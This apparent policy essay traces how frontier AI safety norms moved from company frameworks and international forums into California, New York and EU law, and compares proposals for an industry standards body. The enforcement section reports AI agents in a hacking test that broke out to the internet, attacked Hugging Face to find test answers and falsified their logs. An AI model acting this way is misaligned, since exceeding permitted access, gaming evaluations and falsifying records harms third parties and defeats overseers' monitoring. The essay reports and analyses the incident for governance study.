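The World Economic Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance, now called the AI Global Alliance, in June 2023 to speed up work on ethical guidelines and governance frameworks for generative AI (World Economic Forum, 2023). The Alliance's stated purpose is to drive the adoption of transparent and accountable AI, and it has 603 members from more than 500 organisations (World Economic Forum, *About the AI Global Alliance*). Its steering committee, which reviews the Alliance's work, includes executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and ministers from Rwanda and Singapore (World Economic Forum, *Our Partners*).

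The focus of the Alliance's reports has changed in the same way as its name. In 2024 the Alliance published a framework for policy and regulation. Its seven reports from the first half of 2026 are mainly about how companies can use AI and how countries can build the infrastructure for it. One covers when to trust AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, but none proposes a limit on what frontier models may do.

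Frontier AI gets more attention in a separate group of experts on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, chairs it with Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* lists five papers published between October 2025 and July 2026. One argues that governments should prepare for such AI now because they cannot predict when it will arrive. Another suggests watching models' hacking abilities as an early sign of progress. The papers identify problems, and through Murakami the group also has a direct link to a government testing institute, although there is no public sign that the institute has changed its tests as a result.

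Forum staff also promote norms that others wrote. Callegari and Alaamer's *Diverging paths to AI governance* recommends the Hiroshima AI Process to countries that have no AI law. The process is a voluntary code and reporting scheme that the G7 launched in 2023. The paper presents the Forum's own guidance as a way for companies to profit from reporting. Such publicity can help a norm spread, but the G7 decided what the code and reporting scheme contained.

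Participants at the January 2026 meeting in Davos discussed AI at length, but the meeting produced no published commitment on frontier models. The World Economic Forum's *How Davos dialogue delivers* (2026) lists concrete results in five areas. The AI result is the expansion of a programme that recognises organisations for practical uses of the technology and now covers 33 of them. *What Davos Said About AI This Year* (Landay and Parli, 2026) reports that leaders concentrated on financial returns, national control of AI and changes at work. It also mentions closed roundtables on governance, but outsiders cannot tell what these achieved.

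The most relevant public session, between Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, produced no agreement. Hassabis said that international minimum safety standards for releasing models were "vitally needed" and that a slightly slower pace might be good. Amodei also wanted more time, but thought an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. Instead, he wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. He said the pace would then depend on competition between himself and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

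### Bilderberg

The Bilderberg Meeting is a private conference for politicians, executives, academics and journalists from Europe and North America. It first met in 1954 at the Hotel de Bilderberg in the Netherlands, and about 130 people now attend each year. The organisers publish the names of the participants and a list of topics, but no minutes, and they say the meeting passes no resolutions and issues no policy statements. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis were on the list in 2023, and AI safety was a topic in 2024. Some former participants have said the meetings played a role in the early history of the European Community, but outsiders cannot check this without minutes. The published lists show that people who make decisions about AI have talked there in private. They contain no text that a government could have adopted,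 so they show neither that Bilderberg sets AI policy nor that it has no effect.

### Followers or captors

Sceptics think such forums mostly reflect what powerful people already want. Donald Trump and Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, announced a "framework deal" on Greenland during the 2026 meeting in Davos. *4 takeaways from Davos 2026* (Markovitz, Hall and Whiting, 2026) presents the deal as an example of dialogue at work, but it is also consistent with the sceptical view, because a US president and the head of NATO can meet whenever they like. Value-at-risk also fits that view, since the banks that benefited most were already using it. The Volcker Rule fits it badly, because the largest banks opposed the rule.

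Critics worry that forums give companies power they would not otherwise have. Their main example is the partnership that the World Economic Forum and the United Nations signed in June 2019, which covers subjects including climate, health, education and digital cooperation. More than 200 civil society groups asked the UN Secretary-General to end it. They argued that it gave large companies privileged access to UN staff and discussions, and that it would make the UN appear to serve the businesses it was supposed to help govern.

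The Forum replies that it is an impartial platform that brings different sides together and takes no decisions for them. Børge Brende, then its president, said at the end of the 2026 meeting that it was "not supposed to be an echo chamber of consensus". The Forum also points to its openness. Livestreams from that meeting had 32 million views, according to the World Economic Forum's *Stakeholder metrics and disclosures*. This only partly answers the charge of secrecy, because the public can watch the panels but companies pay for the closed roundtables. The Forum also claims credit for "tangible outcomes" when it describes Davos to its members. If those claims are right, it has enough influence for the critics' question about access to matter, even though it takes no decisions.

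Sceptics and critics each have some evidence, and their views are less opposed than they look. The sceptics are mostly describing companies that already have access to ministers and gain little from a closed roundtable, while the critics are mostly describing poor countries' delegations and charities, which may lose a good deal if ministers arrive at the official negotiations with their minds made up.

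### Telling a cause from a host

A forum causes a norm if the norm would have been different, or would have come much later, without it. It hosts a norm if people who had already settled on the norm announce it there. The signing looks the same in both cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

Distinctive content is the most useful evidence of a forum's influence. If a regulator copies an unusual number or phrase that appeared only in the forum's text, the text probably had an effect. The 1996 amendment fails this test. A change of position is also good evidence if minutes, letters or diaries link it to the meeting. Archives usually open decades later, and until then researchers depend on interviews with participants, who tend to overstate how persuasive they were.

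Comparing attendees with non-attendees is unreliable because organisers invite people who are already influential or interested, and who would probably act differently anyway. A list of failures would help more, but the lists the Forum publishes are of successes. If it published every initiative it had launched since 2000 and what became of each, outsiders could see whether Gavi was typical.

By September 2026, OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a proposal by Hassabis, who had called for minimum standards on stage in Davos eight months earlier. To credit Davos with the body, a researcher would need to find that the companies began their talks there, or that one of them changed its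 mind after that week. The public record suggests otherwise. The journalist who chaired the Davos session with Hassabis and Amodei had interviewed them together in Paris a year before, and Amodei said that he had discussed the risks of AI with Hassabis many times. Company heads can also reach governments without Davos, as they did over lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian in 2026.

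## How pledges on frontier AI safety moved into law

Frontier AI developers now have binding safety duties in California and the EU, and much of what those duties require comes from policies that companies first wrote for themselves. The clearest case is the norm that a developer should publish and follow a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. This norm went from one company's policy to a California statute in two years. Two international summits took up the norm during that time, but judging by the drafting records, they played a smaller part in its move into law than the dates suggest.

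### From company policies to the Seoul summit

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic promised to strengthen its security and safeguards before release, and to pause the training of more capable models if it could not put the necessary protections in place in time. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

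The British government picked up the idea within weeks. Before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies and issued its own list of good practices, which included policies of this kind. As Habuka and Socol de la Osa note in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), 29 countries and regions, including China, endorsed the summit's declaration, but it gave no company a specific task.

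At the second summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them, and describe what it would do if it could not do so.

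Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published frameworks in the first half of February 2025. Four large companies are unlikely to have finished such documents in the same fortnight by chance, so the deadline probably mattered. By March, 12 of the 20 signatories had a framework, up from three when the Seoul summit opened, and the other eight faced no penalty.

### The EU's code of practice

EU member governments gave the AI Act final approval on the day the companies signed their pledge in Seoul, so the act cannot have drawn on that pledge. Its Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The act left the details to a code of practice, whose drafters had to take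 international approaches into account.

The code appeared on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter covers nearly everything in the Seoul text and adds detail, such as deadlines for reporting incidents, though it differs on publication. A signatory must give its framework to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose models, but has to publish only a summary, and only if that helps to reduce risk. The European version of the norm therefore puts more weight on writing and following a framework than on publishing it.

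Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets Article 55. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the act.

### California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 would fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones. Developers of covered models must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and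 the risks of using the model inside the company.

The law holds each company to the framework it wrote, but does not set the thresholds or specify which tests to run. A developer that promises to have three outside teams test each model breaks the law if it releases one after only two have finished, while a competitor that promised no outside tests can legally run none. Companies may also rewrite their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

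Two clauses bring outside documents into the law. A developer must explain in its framework how it approaches national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, but it need not adopt any of them. California's Office of Emergency Services may also accept a federal guidance document in place of the state's own incident-reporting rules. A company that chooses this option breaks California law if it then fails to meet the guidance, even if the guidance is not binding under federal law.

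New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists the changes, which included lower penalties, a new oversight office and a $500 million revenue threshold in place of one based on computing costs. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

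| | Seoul Commitments (May 2024) | EU code, safety chapter (July 2025) | California's SB 53 (September 2025) | New York's RAISE Act (final version, March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | Statute | Statute, from January 2027 |
| Thresholds | Company defines intolerable risk, with outside input | Company defines measurable risk tiers | Company describes its own | Company describes its own |
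| Evaluation | Before release and, where appropriate, during training | Before release, normally with outside evaluators as well | Company describes its method and publishes a summary of results | Company describes its method |
| Incident reports | No duty | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect models against insiders and outside attackers | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights |
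| Penalties | None | Under the act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who checks | Nobody | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general can sue | Office in the financial regulator; attorney general |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The largest difference in the table is in the penalties. A company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion risks a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million per violation in California.

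### The promise to stop

No American law contains a counterpart to the Seoul signatories' promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The EU code has a version of this promise, under which signatories may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. California came close to adopting a stricter version. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and would have required outside audits and the means to shut a model down. Both chambers passed it, but Newsom vetoed it that September.

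Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it would give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI's leadership had opposed it, and eight members of Congress from California had called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk was also harder to agree on than SB 53's duty to publish a framework, which leaves the acceptable level of risk to each company. Under the ban, a court or an official would eventually have to set that level. The first version of New York's bill contained a similar ban, but the table of contents of the final article, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), lists no section for one.

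SB 53 can still bind a company to the promise, because a developer that writes it into its framework has to keep it. The developer can later remove the promise, but then has 30 days to explain why. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has warned that many of them are quietly walking back their commitments.

### Enforcement at the end of 2026

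SB 53's first serious test came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that AI agents in an internal hacking test had gained unauthorised internet access and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had found, and 700 joined the attack. On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

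Most categories of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis written two and a half weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

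An incident can be reportable without causing injury if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The agents had falsified some of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the incident was reportable. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the answer is "far from clear" under the California, New York and Illinois laws. The EU code requires signatories to report cyberattacks within five days, but it is debatable whether that covers a model that no customer has used.

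California could also ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework, since failing to do so is a violation even if nobody is hurt. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached the framework's "critical" level for hacking, which calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI did not directly answer whether they had. In August it said that a later model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold and that it had paused some internal work until its security improved (Fortune, 2026). The pause suggests that the framework affects what the company does. But OpenAI wrote the threshold and decided when a model had crossed it, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company's reading of its own text was unreasonable.

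Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating, with no public sign of a penalty so far. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory outside verification, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Bonta and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

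New York is still setting up the bodies that will oversee and enforce its RAISE Act. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*, 2026). On 10 November it opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's law, like New York's, starts in 2027. In the EU, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

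### What the drafting record shows

The Assembly committee's analysis names three inspirations for SB 53: SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and a report by experts whom Newsom convened after his veto. It does not mention the Seoul summit. SB 1047 dates from February 2024, three months before the summit, and already required a written safety protocol. One of the statute's findings, however, states that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", though not all of them reported enough. Anthropic made the same point in its letter of support, saying the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did.

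The wording of SB 53 also shows that its distinctive content can be traced to Washington and the companies without Seoul. The law measures training in "integer or floating-point operations" and sets the threshold at 10^26. Both the phrase and the number appear in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The phrase "unreleased model weights" appears in the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 and later in the Seoul text, so California could have taken it from either source.

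The summits probably contributed less directly. The Seoul summit helped spread the practice from three companies to twelve, which made it easier for legislators to call it an industry norm. The committee also took much of its account of the risks from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The case for the summits' influence is stronger in Europe, because the act required the drafters of the code to consider international approaches, and the Seoul text was the most detailed that companies had already accepted.

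Legislators went beyond the companies' Seoul pledges by requiring incident reports to the state and protecting whistleblowers, both of which the expert report discussed. Senator Scott Wiener added most of the duties in July 2025, and his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits that report. The companies had more influence over what was removed. By September the bill had lost its independent audits, its maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and its revenue threshold had risen from $100 million to $500 million. The committee's staff attributed the changes to opponents' concerns, while Winshell (2025) blames lobbying by the technology industry in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

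Anthropic had a commercial reason to want some law. It warned in its letter that without one, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. Kapstein saw the same dilemma among bank supervisors, but here the companies face it, and Anthropic asked the state to resolve it.

New York plainly borrowed from California. Its final act repealed and replaced the 2025 version. In the New York State Senate's text, the last legislative finding matches the last finding of SB 53 almost word for word, with "and" in place of "but". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) also says that SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. The report is not neutral, since one of its authors co-led Newsom's expert group, but the matching text supports it. New York's original bill had passed before California added its framework duty to SB 53, so New York arrived at that duty independently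 and later adopted California's wording.

### How the OECD's definition of AI entered statutes

The OECD's definition of an AI system is a better example of a forum's text becoming law. The OECD first adopted a definition in its AI principles of May 2019, and the US Congress used almost the same words in a 2020 statute. In November 2023 the OECD dropped the requirement for "human-defined objectives", which had fitted generative models badly. The revised definition allows objectives to be "explicit or implicit" and requires a system to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

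EU negotiators were then settling the final text of the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques. Article 3 of the final 2024 act drops the list and closely follows the OECD's revised wording, including "explicit or implicit objectives". According to the preamble, the definition should align with the work of international organisations. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, adopted in May 2024, uses nearly the same definition. SB 53 does too, although its drafters probably took it from a 2024 California law that had already put a version into several state statutes.

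The unusual wording, the timing and the stated reason all point to the OECD as the source of the definition. The definition was also easier to adopt than a safety threshold would have been. It was precise enough to copy, and governments gained from sharing it because a company selling in several countries could decide once whether a product counted as AI. The definition covers software that has learned from past decisions to rank job applicants, but not a spreadsheet that adds up a column using rules a person wrote. By itself, the definition imposes no duties on sellers, so companies had less reason to fight over it.

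### What the Hiroshima Process has changed

The G7 leaders issued the Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct in October 2023. Many governments support it, but few organisations report on it. Its eleven actions include testing models for risks, publishing their limits, sharing information about incidents and labelling AI-generated content. The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems", a phrase the G7 deliberately left loose, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa.

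In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor the code. The OECD turned the code's eleven actions into a questionnaire, tested it with 20 organisations and opened it to all in February 2025. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the organisations that advised on the design. Seventeen organisations published answers in the first wave that April, including a preparatory school but not Meta or Mistral. By 4 May 2026, 25 organisations had published answers and 66 countries and regions had joined a group of supporters, according to the web page *Hiroshima AI Process* by CAIDP, an American advocacy group. The OECD is now testing a shorter version of the questionnaire.

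The questionnaire's main benefit is that readers can compare companies' answers to the same questions, such as how OpenAI and NEC handle incidents. But the OECD does not check the answers, and it cannot penalise a company that does not respond or breaks its commitments. The reports probably add little for the largest developers, whose frameworks already describe how they handle severe risks. CAIDP welcomed the reports and urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law.

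National rules overlap a good deal with the Hiroshima code, but this does not show that the code influenced them because, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out, the code built on policies that G7 members already had. An earlier version of their study, CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, suggests other ways the code could gain force. Buyers could write it into contracts, and judges could use it to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Either would create a penalty for breaching the code without any new law.

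## The bodies competing to set frontier AI standards

Neither American nor European law sets the level of danger at which a developer must withhold a frontier model. The statutes in California and New York leave that threshold to each company, and the EU's code largely does too. During 2026 several bodies offered to write common standards: the G7, two coalitions of governments, a group of three American companies, the White House and a network of government testing institutes. The United Nations and China have plans of their own. These bodies differ in who decides, what text they have produced, which companies it covers and what happens to a company that breaks it. Hardly any of them can yet punish a breach, and much therefore depends on whether a government could later make the text binding.

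### The G7 lunch at Évian

On 17 June 2026, the last day of their summit in Évian, France, the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of about ten AI companies. The guest list included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with smaller firms such as Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France and Sakana AI from Japan (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

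Hassabis asked the governments for a standards body, led by the United States, that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Amodei urged them to "resist the temptation to splinter" into conflicting national rules. Altman told them not to hand their responsibilities to companies like his own. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the executives' offer self-serving, because a company that sells everywhere gains most from uniform rules, but recommends accepting it if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. Its models are FATF and the Basel Committee, whose standards gained force only when banks and national regulators acted on them.

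The other governments had a new reason to be wary of American leadership. A week before the lunch, the US government had barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on unspecified national security grounds, and Anthropic had to suspend them for every customer. A European researcher told Chan that the episode showed how vulnerable countries are if they lose access to advanced models. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to the summit that it showed the need to diversify. A common standard written by the US would spare companies from conflicting rules, but it would not protect Canada or Germany from another such order.

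The G7 cannot bind companies, and its members are free to ignore its statements. But heads of government heard Hassabis's idea at the lunch, and he published a detailed version four weeks later.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

In September the leaders of a different group of countries published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which has 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, or because the call was open to later signatories. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

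Under the call, companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, support verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The wording about testing is odd, because only a government can make testing mandatory. Of the signatories, the European Commission is best placed to act, because it can now fine developers under the AI Act.

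Seven weeks later France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration. The signatories made three commitments, which Government.nl sets out:

- A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and put them in a public repository.
- Responsibility according to each party's role. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation.
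- Shared reporting of serious incidents and early warnings, between companies, between governments, and between the two.

The shutdown mechanisms that developers promised must also cover training and internal use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face at that stage, before any customer had the models. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and recognised that the law should settle who is liable for large-scale damage.

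The November text is weaker than the September one on the points that would burden companies most. The leaders had called for mandatory tests and sufficient access for evaluators, but the developers in Paris agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. The leaders had also wanted UN members to explore an international institution, while the Paris signatories agreed to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". The text was probably weakened to get companies to sign, but the governments had also changed, and only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts.

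The promise of strict compliance is the clause most likely to matter later. It requires nothing in a country whose authorities have no standard for frontier models. But if Canada adopted a testing standard next year, OpenAI and Anthropic would already have publicly promised to follow it, so they would find it awkward to argue that the standard was unreasonable in principle. The declaration sets no penalty for a company that argues this anyway.

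Seven of the nine companies that signed in Paris had been on the guest list at Évian, so the declaration looks like a continuation of the French presidency's work at the G7. Google DeepMind, Meta and Sakana AI were also at Évian or due there, but did not sign. Neither did Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer. Four of the G7's seven members signed, but the United States, Germany and Italy did not, and nor did China. However, the signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three strongest developers, so the declaration covers more of frontier AI development than the list of countries suggests.

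### How FINRA works

The industry's own plan used FINRA, the American brokers' regulator, as its starting model. FINRA's power over its members comes almost entirely from its statute and its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. By its own count, FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms and 630,000 registered individuals. Members' fees fund it. FINRA's staff draft each rule and send it for approval to the board, where public representatives must outnumber those from the industry. FINRA then files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and must approve or reject it, normally within 45 days and at most within 240. Minor rules can take effect on filing.

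FINRA also inspects and punishes firms. Suppose a firm's salespeople push retired customers into risky bonds because the commissions are high. FINRA's examiners find the pattern in the trading records, and its enforcement staff bring a case. A panel, usually one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, hears the case and fines the firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. If it loses and does not pay, FINRA can suspend or expel it. An expelled firm generally cannot stay in business, since the law requires membership. FINRA can likewise bar individuals from working in the industry.

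The SEC's control has grown over time. In the 1930s its chairman, William O. Douglas, said the government should ideally keep a loaded shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says the agency is now "standing in the room", as it increasingly determines the rules and reviews FINRA's decisions. Cato considers some of this justified because FINRA can fine firms and shut them out of the market, which goes far beyond publishing good practice.

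### From Hassabis's proposal to a body without a supervisor

On 14 July Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA and funded by the AI companies. It would vet models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous (Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He argued that artificial general intelligence was probably only a few years away and that there was little time to prepare.

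Within days, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was already considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the regulator would report to the SEC. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) names Bessent and Republican Senator Dave McCormick as supporters of the idea, which it opposes.

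Part of the appeal was dissatisfaction with the existing arrangements. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Later that month, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models through export controls, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both sets of restrictions after informal negotiations. In Lawfare's assessment, neither side thinks this improvisation works. The export controls were nevertheless the strongest action any government took against a frontier model in 2026, and they rested on ordinary export law, with no new standard or agreed test.

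A supervised regulator would have needed at least an executive order, and more likely a statute to make membership compulsory. The draft order did not win enough support within the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in late September that the three companies had then decided to go ahead without the government. They tentatively call the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers remain undefined (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies had not announced a launch by early December.

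The plan therefore copies FINRA's funding model but lacks most of its enforcement power. A developer expelled by the Authority could keep releasing models, because no law would require membership. The Authority would have to rely on reputation, or on customers and insurers that insisted on its certificate.

### The case for an industry regulator and Steele's objection

The best argument for self-regulation is that the government cannot yet do the job. Law professor Kevin Frazier writes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of highly capable models or judging whether companies' precautions are adequate. The people who understand the models mostly work for the companies, and a body funded by the companies can match their salaries. The Washington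 Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) also points out that frontier AI develops faster than federal agencies can write rules. A year earlier, the newspaper had published an article in favour of abolishing FINRA and similar bodies as opaque and unaccountable.

Speed is a weaker argument for a supervised body than for an unsupervised one, since the model that prompted a rule could be replaced before 240 days of SEC review were over. But supervision would give the body's rules binding force, which the Authority's would lack. It would also help with the constitutional problem, because American courts have generally let private bodies help to regulate only where a public agency has the final say. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that even FINRA fails this test. The courts have not gone that far, but in 2024 a federal appeals court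 held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through its fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An unsupervised Authority would avoid the constitutional objection only because it would exercise no government power.

Supervision also brings protection from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. In 1963 the Supreme Court held the New York Stock Exchange liable for ordering its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Dallas broker without explanation or a hearing, partly because no agency had the power to review the order. In 1975 the Court let the same exchange fix commission rates, because the SEC could review them. If leading AI companies agreed to slow down, or froze out a rival by denying it a certificate, their position would be closer to the 1963 case. American law treats the writing of technical standards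 more leniently, so the Authority could probably publish tests safely. Coordinating a slowdown, the boldest part of Hassabis's proposal, would be much riskier without a public supervisor.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, draws the opposite lesson from finance to the one the companies draw. In *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026), he accepts that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. Two episodes support his argument, though neither is a perfect match.

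The clearer case concerns FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which both ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, and in 1994 two economists outside the association used published prices to show that for many large companies the dealers almost never used odd eighths. The gap between buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents a share, when it might have been 12.5. A customer who bought and sold 1,000 shares paid $250 for the gap instead of a possible $125. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the association had not adequately enforced the rules against its dealers, and the association moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary.

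The other episode shows the weakness of voluntary rules. From 2004 the five largest independent investment banks could opt in to SEC supervision of their whole groups. By the end of September 2008 Lehman Brothers had collapsed, Bear Stearns had been sold, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and the other two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". Because a public agency ran the programme, its failure is evidence against voluntary commitments in general more than against industry bodies. The White House accord is open to the same criticism.

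The small number of companies is another difficulty. FINRA loses little by expelling one of its 3,200 firms. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paid equal shares, the Authority would lose a third of its income by expelling one of them, along with much of its claim to speak for the industry. Elizabeth Wilkins of the Roosevelt Institute, which also published Steele's article, objects to who would be included. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) argues for public power over AI development, with workers and civil society taking part. FINRA's inspections are also infrequent for a fast-moving industry. FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that FINRA is moving some firms from a four-year to a six-year examination cycle. An AI inspector on a six-year cycle would miss many generations of models.

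The EU, California and New York have laws and agencies to enforce them, but defenders of self-regulation can fairly argue that the only alternative in Congress, at least for now, is nothing. Steele's narrow role and the companies' plan could also coexist. The Authority is well placed to write test methods and certify auditors, but badly placed to decide how much risk the public should bear, because its founders would profit from allowing more.

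### The White House accord

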